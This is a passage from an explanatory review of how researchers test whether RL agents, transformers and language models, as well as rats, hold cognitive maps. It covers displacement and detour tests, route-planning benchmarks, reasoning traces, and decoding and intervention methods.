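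The agents spent most of their time close to walls, apparently because bumping into things was their only way of finding out where they were. They almost never succeeded when they had only the latest observation, and their performance kept improving until their memory covered about 1,000 steps, or roughly 89 metres of travel. By contrast, an agent trained in a single building with a fixed coordinate system learned nearly perfect routes there but failed every test in a new building.

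Wijmans and colleagues tested what the memory contained by giving it to another agent. The first agent travelled from a start, S, to a target, T. A second agent with the same design then began at S with a copy of the first agent's final memory and also had to reach T. The team had trained the second agent separately to use such memories, but it had never been in the building. Its SPL was 85.0%, about as high as that of the best agents that could see.

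The jump from 62.9% to 85.0% overstates the memory's contribution, because the team tested the second agent only on runs the first had completed, and SPL counts a failed run as zero. Leaving out the failures would raise the first agent's score to about 66%. A better comparison is with second agents that started with either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network that the team had moved along the same path. Agents given the trained memory scored 13 SPL points higher than either group.

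The second agent saved distance in two ways. It skipped most of the first agent's excursions, where it had gone off in a loop and come back. In a sample of 216 runs, 62% contained at least one excursion, and the average excursion was 8.2 metres long. The second agent also cut across space that the first had never entered. On runs where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second was on average 32 cm from the nearest point of the first agent's path. That isn't much more than the width of its body, so it seems to have cut corners more often than it found wholly new routes.

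The memory was equally useful when the second agent began at T and had to get back to S. This is the strongest sign that the memory contained more than a list of moves or a link from each place to an action, because both would lead the agent the wrong way. On the return, the second agent also strayed further from the old path, by 55 cm on average.

In one version, the start and goal stayed the same and only the initial heading differed. In the other, the start and goal swapped places, so neither version changed only the start. A strict displacement test would have started the second agent at a third point, C, with the memory of a run from S to T. The agents also always received their own coordinates, so they never had to work out where they were. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter definition of a cognitive map requires an agent to be able to reach the goal from any start without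 being told where that start is.

The team also trained separate networks to decode the memory. A simple classifier could detect from the memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the agent had just hit something, although the agent had no collision sensor. The classifier reached 96% using only ten of the memory's 3,072 units. Another network drew a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The overlap between the predicted and true plans, divided by their combined area, averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network. Some plans correctly showed walls that the agent had never touched. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often added a parallel one to make a corridor. The decoder must have learned from other buildings that corridors have two walls, so not everything in the plan came from the agent's memory.

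The decoders were less accurate at recovering the agent's past positions during excursions than during the rest of a run. This partly explains the short cuts, since the second agent was unlikely to repeat an excursion that the memory no longer contained.

The results were mixed for agents with a depth camera. An untrained network's memory gave slightly better floor plans than a trained one's on the overlap measure (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained memory did better on another measure. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps emerge only when a task has no easier solution. An agent that can see the next doorway may have little need to remember the building's layout.

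### Signs of planning in a foraging agent

An agent with a map in memory might use it to plan, or only to choose the next step. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for signs of planning in a recurrent network that had to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators to survive in a 96-by-96 grid. Food grew in scattered patches that ran out and slowly refilled, so the agent had to remember several patches and move between them for thousands of steps. The training was model-free, meaning the agent learned its policy from rewards without a separate model for predicting the effects of its actions, but the researchers added an objective that made the network keep track of its position.

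The agent began each episode in an unfamiliar arena. It first looped out from the centre and back several times, each time in a new direction, and later moved more directly between the patches it had found. It tended to return to patches that it had visited recently and that had yielded a lot of food. A decoder could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from the network's internal activity, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard as a strong indication of planning.

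This evidence is suggestive, but an agent's future position can be predictable without a plan. If an agent always takes the same path from one patch to the next, its position in 50 steps can be predicted from the path alone. Predictability may also depend on how familiar the surroundings are. Wijmans and colleagues could decode their blind agents' future positions better than chance ten steps ahead, but not further, because the agents could not foresee when they would have to turn back. The foraging agents spent much longer in each arena and often returned to places they knew.

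The foraging study did not change only the starting point either, since the whole arena was new in every episode. But a displacement test would fit it well. After the agent had explored an arena, an experimenter could move it to another explored square and see whether it took a direct route to a good patch.

### A remembered path and a remembered map

Researchers who write an agent's strategy themselves know what its memory contains without having to decode it. *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-written strategies in a grid where barriers filled 30% of the squares and a tenth of the barriers moved every day. The agent left home each day to look for food and could see only the four neighbouring squares. This was a repeated detour test, because the barriers changed while the start stayed the same.

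One agent repeated the action it had taken on each square the day before, much like a stimulus-response policy. Another used its memories of where it had seen barriers and food to build a map, then searched the map for a route. When either agent's main strategy failed, it explored the squares it had visited least that day. In a 15-by-15 grid, the agent that repeated its actions needed 209 steps on average to reach the food, and the agent with the map needed 80. An agent that only explored needed 250, so remembering the path helped little. An agent with complete knowledge of the grid would have needed 15.5 steps on average.

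The agent with the path did badly partly because it sometimes slipped. On 2% of moves, the agent ended up somewhere other than intended, such as one square to the side. If the previous day's path did not include that square, the agent with the path had no action stored for it and had to explore. The agent with the map could plan again from wherever it believed it was. When nothing moved and there were no slips, the difference between the agents was smaller, but the agent with the map still did better. The agent with the path kept repeating the detours in its original path, so it averaged 28.7 steps over the last ten of 30 days, compared with 16.4 for the agent with the map.

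Both agents estimated their positions by adding up their own movements, so each slip made the estimate worse for the rest of the day. With enough slips, the map became less useful than the simple strategy of following the smell of the food and moving at random when stuck.

Madani and colleagues also tried a deep Q-network (DQN). In a grid with no barriers and no slips, it averaged 80 steps over the first 20 days and 20 steps over 200 days. When barriers filled a tenth of the squares, its learning became unstable, and on some days it took tens of thousands of steps. The agent with the map also did better than the agent with the remembered path when the food moved. When the food alternated between two corners, the agent with the map averaged about 35 steps with five days of memories and 178 if it could remember only the day before, while the agent with the remembered path needed more than 200.

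### Planning after random exploration

The agent with the map used a planning method that its designers had written for a grid. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* whether a neural network could learn enough for planning by wandering without a goal. They refer to a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik, in which rats explored a maze for ten days without food. Once food appeared, they soon made almost as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there from the start.

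The team's agent learned two things from its random walks. One network learned to predict the next observation from the current one and an action. Another learned how often one observation follows another after a given number of steps, $\tau$. It practised by telling pairs of observations that were really $\tau$ steps apart from pairs that the team had matched at random. Its output is an estimate of

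$$G(x,y,\tau) \approx \log\frac{p(y \mid x,\tau)}{p_0(y)}$$

where $p(y \mid x,\tau)$ is the probability that a walk from $x$ will be at $y$ after $\tau$ steps, and $p_0(y)$ is how common $y$ is in general.

To reach a goal $g$ from its current position $x$, the agent predicts the outcome $\hat{x}_a$ of each action $a$ and calculates how much closer that would bring it:

$$\Delta_\tau(a) = e^{G(\hat{x}_a,\,g,\,\tau)} - e^{G(x,\,g,\,\tau)}$$

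The greedy version of the planner takes the action with the largest gain for any value of $\tau$, observes where it ends up, and repeats the calculation. Far from the goal, it uses large values of $\tau$ because a short random walk would almost never reach the goal. Near the goal, it tends to use smaller values.

Kong and colleagues' method is close to the successor representation that an agent learns by random exploration. It differs mainly in keeping a separate estimate for each number of steps and adding a one-step transition model. Both networks stay fixed during a test, so a new wall would probably cause the same trouble as it did for the successor agent in the grid.

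Kong and colleagues tested the agent in two simulated mazes, Large and Giant, on 20 start-goal pairs in each, with the start and goal at least 20 cells apart. The greedy planner reached the goal in 97% of runs in the Large maze and 85% in the Giant one. Given overhead images instead of coordinates, it succeeded in 95% and 78% of runs. The best results from comparison methods trained on random data were 47% and 30%. The comparison isn't quite even, because those methods learned from a quarter as many steps and from a different kind of random movement.

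The start and the goal both varied, so again this did not test a change of start alone. The test was stricter in one respect, because the agent had never received a reward for any route and so had no habit of running to any goal. But the random walks had covered the whole maze, so training included every start.

The team then restricted the walks to part of the maze but kept their total length at four million steps. The table gives the greedy planner's success rate on five standard tasks in each maze.

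| Share of the maze explored | Large maze | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% | 0% |
| 50% | 24% | 3% |
| 75% | 56% | 36% |
| 100% | 92% | 76% |

The planning method was the same in every row, so the failures came from gaps in what the agent had learned, as they did for the planner with a strip map in the five-by-five grid. The amount of experience also mattered. After a walk of 100,000 steps, which visited each cell of the Giant maze about 73 times on average, the planner still succeeded only 1% of the time.

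Even the direction an agent faces at the start can matter. In a simulated apartment, the team trained the planner on first-person images from walks that turned 30 degrees at a time, then tested it with 36 possible headings, many of which it had never seen. The planner got stuck when it could use the largest values of $\tau$, because these dominated its choices at unfamiliar headings. When the team limited $\tau$ to 512 steps, the planner travelled between two distant points from all three initial headings they tried.

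Kong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated robot task of moving a cube to a given position. With the other version of the planner, which averages the gains over all values of $\tau$, the agent succeeded in 92% of tests after learning from expert demonstrations. Two earlier planners that use learned world models reached 74% and 86%. In a separate comparison, the new planner did slightly better after learning only from demonstrations with random errors (91%) than only from expert ones (88%). Kong and colleagues suggest that the errors may have exposed it to more of the ways one situation can lead to another.

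The robot tests didn't measure the effect of a large displacement, because each test started at a point in a recorded demonstration and the goal was the situation 25 steps later in the same recording. The agent therefore always started in a situation that a demonstrator had been in, with a goal that the same demonstrator had then reached.

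## Results from language models

A language model can act only by producing text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it gives directions, each token such as "north" is a move. The start and the goal are places named in the text, and the route is the list of moves between them. An experimenter can therefore displace the start by changing a single word. The model often gets no feedback on where each move has taken it, so it has to work out its position from the moves so far.

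The right test depends on where the model gets its information about the layout. It may have learned a city's streets in training and stored them in its weights, the numbers that are set during training and fixed afterward. It may read a description of the layout in its context, the text it can draw on while answering. Or it may explore the layout itself and rely on a record of what it found. A model could do well in one case and badly in the others.

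### Routes learned in training

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained language models only on directions for Manhattan, without showing them a map. They took pickup and drop-off points from a public dataset of taxi rides and generated the routes themselves, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination, a list of turns and a marker for the end of the ride. The models were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and learned to predict the next token.

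One model learned from shortest routes. Another learned from routes that were shortest after street lengths were changed slightly to imitate the effect of traffic. A third learned from random walks.

No origin-destination pair appeared in both the training data and the test. Each test question was therefore a mild displacement test, since the model would normally have been trained on routes to the destination, but never on one starting from this origin. The model trained on shortest routes gave the true shortest route 97% of the time. It can't have memorised a route for every pair, because there are about 21 million pairs and it trained on 2.9 million routes. But the new origin may often have been on a trained route to the same destination, because a shortest route contains the shortest route to its destination from every intersection along the way.

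The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a different legal turn from which the destination was still reachable, then let the model carry on. This is much like moving a network halfway through a run. The table shows how many routes were valid when the replacement was the legal turn that the model ranked last.

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
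|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

In the 1% column, the model seems to have failed on nearly every route in which the researchers changed even one turn. The shortest routes used in training averaged about 41 tokens, or some 38 turns. If the test routes were about as long, the chance that a route had no changed turns was $0.99^{38}$, or 68%, and the model succeeded 66% of the time. Quanta Magazine described this experiment as blocking 1% of the streets, but the 1% is a share of turns.

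Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used the real streets wherever the directions allowed. When a route included an impossible turn, the algorithm added a street to make the route work. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers crossing other streets. A model that had a correct map but made occasional errors would also produce impossible turns, so the researchers added errors to routes from the true map at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

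Another of their measures, especially relevant to a change of start, checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. An agent with a map should do so, because what it can do from C doesn't depend on how it got there. The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of 1 on this measure, and the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10.

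Simpler checks had missed these problems. Nearly 100% of each model's next turns were legal, but Vafa and colleagues show that legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. In one of their examples, players drop discs into seven columns with 1,000 spaces each. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The random-walk model recovered more of the street map than Vafa and colleagues thought when they concluded that their models were very far from recovering it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's internal activity and found a distinct pattern for nearly every intersection. They could also predict the next intersection from the pattern and a legal move 89% of the time.

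They then displaced the model by changing its internal activity but not the text. Suppose the taxi has reached intersection X, one move from its destination, and intersection T is also one move from the destination but in a different direction. The researchers subtracted the pattern for X from the network's activity and added the pattern for T. In 93% of 200 such tests, the model chose the turn that leads from T to the destination. When they used patterns for random intersections instead, it did so only 8% of the time, so the model was evidently using its map to choose turns.

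Beckmann and colleagues attribute most of the model's impossible turns to losing track of its current intersection. In training, the destination was typically nine moves away at the start of a ride, but in the test used to reconstruct the map, it was typically 32 moves away. Late in a long ride, if the destination was still far away, the pattern for the current intersection became weak, and patterns for other intersections could outweigh it. When they strengthened the correct pattern after every move, success in their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. The other 28% of rides still failed, so either the remedy was only partial or something else was also going wrong.

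In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) had already addressed a related problem in their version of the taxi experiment. They tested only trips that required planning no further ahead than the training trips did, so that errors would more likely reflect a faulty map.

The internal activity of the models trained on shortest routes looks quite different. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% to 17% of the intersections from it, and predicted the next intersection for only 12% to 24% of moves. But both models represented the direction of the destination fairly accurately. They resemble the agent with stored coordinates in the five-by-five grid, which could work out the direction of its goal but had no information about which ways were open.

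### Why wandering produces a better map

The random-walk model was also larger than the shortest-route model (1.5 billion weights versus 89 million) and trained on more routes (91 million versus 2.9 million). These differences are probably not the main reason it handled detours better, because the model trained on routes with traffic also had 1.5 billion weights and trained on 31 million routes, yet it handled detours no better than the shortest-route model.

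A more likely reason is that shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so a model trained on them never has to continue from one. Random walks often go the wrong way, so a model trained on them has to learn which streets leave each intersection, whatever the destination. Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in models of the board game Othello. One trained on artificial games produced nearly perfect games despite detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

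The random-walk model also had an easier task in one respect, because any legal route that reached the destination in fewer than 100 moves counted as valid, however indirect it was.

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, compared the two kinds of training on four-by-four grids, where it was easier to find out how the models worked. Each grid's squares had new, random two-letter names, so the weights could hold only what all the grids had in common, and the models had to infer each layout from the text.

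The foraging model learned to predict the next move and the next square on random walks of 120 steps. If a walk goes from square aq east to px, north to mt, west to rk, and then south, the next name must be aq. The names follow no pattern, so the model can predict aq only by inferring that the four moves form a loop. Another model was trained to output the shortest path between two squares after a walk that visited all 16 squares once. A hybrid model began with the same training, then continued with random walks of 10 to 50 steps in place of the 16-square walk.

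On five-by-five grids, which none of the models had trained on, the foraging model predicted a correct next step 98% of the time. The model trained on complete tours had been perfect at its own task, but got only 3.6% of paths from one edge of the larger grid to the other right. The hybrid got 42% of paths right on five-by-five grids and 17% on six-by-six grids. These figures aren't directly comparable, because predicting a possible next step is much easier than planning a whole path, and the foraging model never had to head for a goal.

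The evidence from inside the networks is more useful. Each network had 12 layers, which process the text in sequence. The researchers erased the activity at all the earlier direction words just before a given layer, then checked whether the model could still complete a loop. For loops of 4 to 12 moves, the foraging model almost always failed when they did this at an early layer, but was always right when they did it at layer 8 or later. By then, it had apparently converted the list of moves into a position and no longer needed the list. A simple decoder could also read each square's coordinates from the activity at about the same layer.

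The two models trained on shortest paths recovered only gradually from layer to layer and depended on the direction words throughout. Baumgartner and colleagues infer that these models keep adding up the moves, as in path integration, instead of settling on a position. The model trained on complete tours even represented squares in mirror-image positions almost identically. Training on random walks made the hybrid more flexible but didn't change this mechanism.

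The difference makes sense given what training rewarded. The foraging model could make better predictions by tracking its position, because random walks often return to old squares by new paths. The other models received feedback only on their output path, not on the input walk, and a shortest path never returns to a square.

After two or three steps, the foraging model was always right, but it also had a strong bias towards going back the way it had come, which is always possible and leads to a square whose name has just appeared in its input. As the walk grew longer, this bias weakened and accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps, then rose above 96% after 30. A researcher who tested the model only on very short walks would have mistaken this bias for a map.

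### A layout described in the prompt

Experimenters can test a general-purpose language model on a new layout by describing it in the prompt. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, turned experiments on people into prompts for eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In one prompt, a lobby has doors to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which has a chest containing $10, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which has a chest containing $50. Variants of the prompt moved the money, blocked a door or opened a shortcut. Other prompts described larger layouts, or replaced the rooms with people or objects.

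GPT-4's average score was 0.99 out of 1 when the goal was one step away and 0.55 when it was three steps away. It scored 0.56 on shortcuts and 0.55 on detours. In the six-room prompt, a guess would be right half the time. The models could list which rooms were connected, but they didn't use the list reliably. More than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans included a connection that didn't exist, and other plans contained loops. Momennejad and colleagues suspected that the models did well mainly when the prompt stated the whole route.

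Those results are for models from 2023. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of Google's 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, made almost no mistakes when the prompt stated the layout explicitly. The prompt gave the position of each of 16 or 25 common words in a grid, then several examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it. It then asked the model to apply the rule to a new word.

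The models did much worse when they had to infer the grid from a random walk, a long string of words, each next to the previous one in the grid. The Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5 had some success when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Smaller open models developed similar internal activity for words that were close together in the grid, but could rarely use this information for the task.

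The walks in this experiment were harder to use than typical directions because they didn't say which way each step went. The models had to work out the grid's shape only from which words followed which. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 date from 2025 and have successors, so their failures on grids may no longer be typical of the best models.

A model can read a layout without turning it into coordinates. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) studied how 11 open models store relationships such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". Models with more than about ten billion weights could infer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. They might do this by giving Carol a position in the family as soon as they read her name, or by storing the two links separately and joining them when asked.

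To find out, the researchers recorded the model's activity for a second text in which Beth was Alice's mother, so that Carol became Alice's sister. They then inserted the part of this activity for the statement about Carol into the model's processing of the first text. If the activity included a position for Carol, the model should now treat her as Alice's sister. In most cases it still treated her as Alice's granddaughter, which suggests that it was joining separate links. The exceptions were clearest in the family trees. A real maze would have far more than two links, but joining links would also work after a change of start, because an agent can search a set of links from any place in it.

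### An example prompt

Text adventure games are a convenient source of displacement tests. In *MANGO* (2024), a model reads the first 70 steps of a walkthrough of the game *Zork I* and then must give directions from the Altar to the Dome Room. The walkthrough includes the three steps between these places, but only in the other direction. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) has a test closer to Tolman's, in which the model follows a walkthrough full of detours and then must find a shortcut that the walkthrough did not show.

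A short prompt can contain a trained route, some earlier exploration and a new start:

> A house has seven rooms. Every door works in both directions, and the only doors are those mentioned here. On Monday you explored. You went from the lamp room east to the bell room, and east again to the boat room. Later you went from the drum room south to the moss room, and south again to the bell room. On Tuesday you started in the lamp room. You went north to the fern room, north to the coin room and east to the drum room, where you found a key. On Wednesday you wake up in the boat room. There is another key in the drum room. Give the shortest route to it as a list of directions.

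Here the lamp room is A, the drum room is B and the boat room is C. A replayed answer is "north, north, east", which repeats Tuesday's moves and fails immediately because the boat room has no north door. A model with only a strip map might answer "west, west, north, north, east", which works but takes five moves because it goes back to the lamp room and then follows the known route. The map-based answer is "west, north, north", through the bell room and the moss room. No sentence in the prompt contains this route, so the model has to find it by joining Monday's two walks and reversing both.

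One correct answer is not enough to show that a language model has a world model. The model might compute that the key is one room west and two rooms north but not use the positions of the doors. Those three moves can go in three orders, so it would still be right a third of the time by chance. The experimenter therefore needs to test many layouts, with different shapes, names and directions.

Pairing each prompt with a slightly different one also helps. If the experimenter deletes the sentence about going south from the drum room, the layout no longer includes the moss room, and the five-move route becomes the correct answer. A model that uses the layout should change its answer, while one that relies on a general sense of direction probably won't. A third version can start in the lamp room to check that the model can follow the description at all.

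### A layout the model explores itself

In a prompt like this one, the experimenter chooses what information the model receives. In *Thinking on Maps*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead let language models explore simplified maps of areas in 15 cities. Each map was a 20-by-20 grid with roads, intersections and 9 to 21 places of interest. The agent could see only the five-by-five area around it. It moved from one place of interest to another until it had visited all of them, then answered questions about directions, distances and routes.

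The researchers varied the information the agent could consult when answering. In the simplest case, it had only the conversation so far. A sequence memory listed the places and intersections in the order the agent visited them, what was visible from each, and the exact routes taken. A graph memory recorded which places and intersections were connected. A map memory also recorded their estimated positions and the shapes of the roads. The table gives the share of route questions that each model answered correctly.

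| Model | Conversation only | Sequence | Graph | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Claude 4.5 | 58% | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 | 73% | 85% | 80% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23% | 58% | 88% | 88% |

There were 60 route questions, so the difference between 92% and 95% is only two questions. The gap between the conversation and the other formats is much larger. All the formats came from the same kind of exploration, so a model that fails with only the conversation may have seen all the information it needs to find the route but be unable to combine it. The exploration strategy made little difference. Gemini's overall score, for example, was 79% under all three strategies.

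The best memory format depended on the question. GPT-5.2 judged directions correctly 75% of the time with the sequence memory but only 32% of the time with the graph. The low graph score is understandable, since a list of connections can be enough to find a route without showing which way is north. More surprisingly, the model scored only 43% with the map memory, which did include positions.

As a displacement test, this experiment has two weaknesses. First, the route questions were multiple choice, so the model only had to pick the shortest of four routes, not produce one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and DeepSeek did no better when it had only the conversation. Second, the software always moved the agent between places along the shortest road, and the sequence memory stored those routes. Some of the correct answers may therefore have been in the memory already, so the model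 didn't need to combine anything to find them. Wei and colleagues don't separate routes the agent had travelled from new ones. A stricter version would ask only about pairs of places the agent had never travelled between, and would have the model write the route itself.

*Theory of Space* (2026) proposes a more direct check. Its agents decide where to look and when they have seen enough. They must write out their map of the surroundings whenever the experimenter asks, because finding an object doesn't reveal how good the agent's map is. But asking for a map may also cause a model to build one it would not have built otherwise. In a displacement test, it would be better to ask for the route from C first and the map afterwards, or to ask for them in separate copies of the run.

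### Maps built before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Given the prompt about the key, such a model can list the seven connections between rooms and search them for a route, as the planner did in the five-by-five grid. The model then passes the test by using a map it wrote out while reasoning. Its weights contain no information about this house, only general skills for turning a description into a list of connections and searching it.

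Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, trained a model to find a path to a goal from descriptions of grids with obstacles. One version learned to answer directly, another to write out an ordinary chain of reasoning first, and a third to write out a full search. The third listed the possible moves from each square and where they led until it reached the goal, then worked backwards to find the path. The training grids were at most 10 by 10. On grids of up to 20 by 20, the first two versions failed when they had to give the whole path at once, but the third often succeeded, although its accuracy fell as the grids became harder.

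The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on whether it writes out its reasoning before answering, though doing so doesn't always help. When Momennejad and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason step by step, its score rose to 1.00 on one kind of shortcut but fell slightly, to 0.50, on another. Lepori and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse without reasoning, while the smaller Flash model sometimes did much better without it. Wei and colleagues had each model first choose a plan and then compare several answers. DeepSeek's overall score rose from 56% to 74%, but Gemini's fell from 86% to 84%.

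Qin and colleagues point out that once a model can reason at length, building a map and using it are no longer clearly separate, because the model may revise the map while it searches. To separate them, an experimenter can run the same test twice, once with reasoning and once with an immediate answer. If the model passes only with reasoning, it probably built the map, or at least the route, while reasoning. If it passes both times, it can find the route using its internal activity alone.

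A written map makes another test possible. The experimenter can stop the model after it has listed the connections, change one of them, and let it continue. If the route changes accordingly, the model is using the list. If the route stays the same, the model may have found it in some other way and written the list without using it, or it may have gone back to the original description. The experimenter can rule out the last possibility by removing the description before the model continues.

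If an agent keeps notes from one run to the next, the experimenter should also read them before calling a start new, to make sure they don't already contain a route from it. A note such as "from the boat room, go west, north, north" is a memorised action sequence, even if the agent worked it out from a map. A list of doors can be used for any start and goal, so it counts as a world model in the sense used here, although it is stored in a file and not in the network.

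If the model can write and run code, it may turn the description into a graph and use a standard program to search it. The program will always find the shortest route if the graph is right, so the test mostly measures whether the model has read the description correctly. This may be all that matters to someone who wants to use the whole system, provided it will have the same tools as in the test. The result is very little evidence of whether the network could plan a route without them.

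To test whether the weights contain a map, the experimenter has to use a layout that the model saw only in training, as Vafa and colleagues did, and not describe it in the prompt. Even then, a model that reasons at length could recall individual streets from training and assemble them into a map while answering. Asking for an immediate answer makes this less likely. Training a small model from scratch on routes alone also helps, because it never learns to write out a search.

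## When the agent fails: no map, or a map it does not use

An agent that goes the wrong way from C may have no map of its surroundings, or it may have a map that a habit overrides. Its path is the same in either case. In rats, experimenters have distinguished the two cases by briefly silencing part of the brain just before the probe and seeing whether the choice changed.

### A place memory behind the habit

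The plus-maze experiment that Geerts and colleagues modelled used this method. In *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate Nucleus with Lidocaine*, Packard and McGaugh (1996) gave rats probe trials from the opposite arm on day 8, after 28 training runs, and on day 16, after 56. Three minutes before each probe, they injected saline or the anaesthetic lidocaine into the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus, which here means the habit-related part of the dorsal striatum. The table shows what each group tended to do.

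| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Went to the old food place | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the old food place | Went to the old food place |

On day 16, the saline rats failed the displacement test. Cahill, Vousden and colleagues (2018), in *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum*, report that about 80% of them repeated the turn. But rats with the same training went to the food's old place when an anaesthetic had inactivated the caudate nucleus. The anaesthetic can't have taught them where the food was, so the information must have survived the second week of training. Packard and McGaugh concluded that the place representation "remains intact" after the shift to habit. Someone who had tested only the saline rats on day 16 would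 have concluded that they had learned only the turn.

On day 8, the rats in the hippocampus group had no preference, although later accounts often describe them as falling back on the turn on both days. After 28 runs, the turning habit was apparently too weak to decide the choice, even without competition from the hippocampus. By day 16 it was strong enough. So the habit grew stronger during the second week, but the place memory didn't fade.

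The rats may not have used a map to reach the food on day 8. They could have followed a compass direction or a habit attached to a familiar junction, and the ordinary plus-maze probe can't rule out either. The experiment still shows that whatever produced the correct choice on day 8 was available on day 16, when untreated rats no longer made that choice, so a failed probe is poor evidence of missing knowledge.

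A new habit can also hide an older one. Goodman describes an experiment in which researchers used light to suppress the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in rats that had learned which way to turn in a T-maze. The learned turn disappeared. The rats then formed a new turning habit, and when the researchers suppressed the region again, the new turn disappeared and the old one came back.

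### How reliable is the shift to habit?

Several laboratories have found that rats go to the place after a little training and repeat the turn after a lot. Goodman cites four such studies, published between 1950 and 1999. He also mentions one in which the shift did not occur because the rats had to solve a separate memory problem throughout training.

Cahill and colleagues expected the usual shift but did not find it. They used Packard and McGaugh's schedule on 12 rats. On day 8, half went to the place and half repeated the turn, and the split was the same on day 16. Eight rats had changed strategy in between, so four must have changed in each direction. In another group of 16 rats, only three repeated the turn after 21 days of training. If rats chose at random, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time.

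The team suggests that stress may explain the difference, since even a harmless injection can push rats towards a habit. These 28 rats had no surgery or injections, whereas all of Packard and McGaugh's rats had an injection just before the probe. Stress can't be the whole explanation, because another 43 of Cahill's rats did have surgery and injections, and after 21 days more of them went to the place than repeated the turn. The timing of the trials may also have mattered, because Cahill and colleagues left 30 seconds between trials, which favours place learning.

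The number of training runs is therefore not enough to diagnose a habit. Probing at several stages is better, and one probe of one animal is weak evidence, because four of Cahill's rats failed on day 8 and passed a week later. Repeated probing is easy with a network, because the experimenter can save copies during training and test each one without affecting the rest. If an early copy reaches B from C and a later copy doesn't, a habit may have taken over. But further training can also overwrite what a network has learned, so the experimenter would still have to check whether the later copy contains the information.

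### Other causes of failure

Habit is only one reason a capable agent can fail to reach B. The table lists four causes, what each tends to look like, and a follow-up that can help identify it.

| Cause | Typical sign | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't tell where it is | It goes to where B would be if B had moved with the start | Add a distinctive landmark in training and repeat the test |
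| The view from C is unlike anything in training | It stands still or moves erratically, even on easy tasks | Start it at A with the appearance of C |
| It no longer seeks the goal | It is slow to leave, goes elsewhere, or ignores the reward when it finds it | Offer the reward directly after the probe |
| Long training has fixed a habit | It makes the trained movement quickly and without exploring | Probe less-trained agents, or disable the habit |

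The mice that searched in the same position relative to a new entrance are a good example of an agent with no map, and the Amidar player that stood still may have had a map it did not use.

Loss of motivation is harder to spot. Geerts and colleagues recount that rats that have eaten their fill tend to switch from going to the same place to making the same turn, so a rat that isn't hungry can look exactly like one with a fixed habit. Starting the animal at A again can't show whether it wants the food, because a habit can carry it to B either way. Goodman reports that in the experiment by De Leonibus and colleagues, animals kept running for the food from their usual start even after it had made them ill. Offering the animal the food is a more direct check.

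Early experiments on latent learning, meaning learning that has no use at the time, show that a lack of motivation can hide what an animal has learned. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they ran to where the food or water had been. Testing them before then would have shown no sign that they had learned either location.

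A network doesn't get hungry, but it may have learned to pursue something that merely coincided with B in training, such as a green door beside B. If the door is elsewhere when the agent starts from C, the agent may head straight for the door, possibly using an excellent map.

### Decoding and intervention

Researchers can record all of a network's internal activity and change any part of it, which gives them better tools than an anaesthetic. The first tool is decoding, in which they train a small separate model, the decoder, to use the network's activity to predict a fact such as the agent's position or the location of a wall. (A decoder is usually called a probe, which is unrelated to a probe trial.) If the decoder predicts the fact much better than it could from an untrained network's activity, the trained network probably contains that information.

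Decoding information from a network's activity doesn't show that the network uses it. The decoder may also supply some of the information, as seems to have happened when Wijmans and colleagues' decoder drew corridor walls that their blind agents had never touched. With the second tool, intervention, researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing the activity and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. Baumgartner and colleagues did something similar when they erased a model's direction words to find out when it no longer relied on them.

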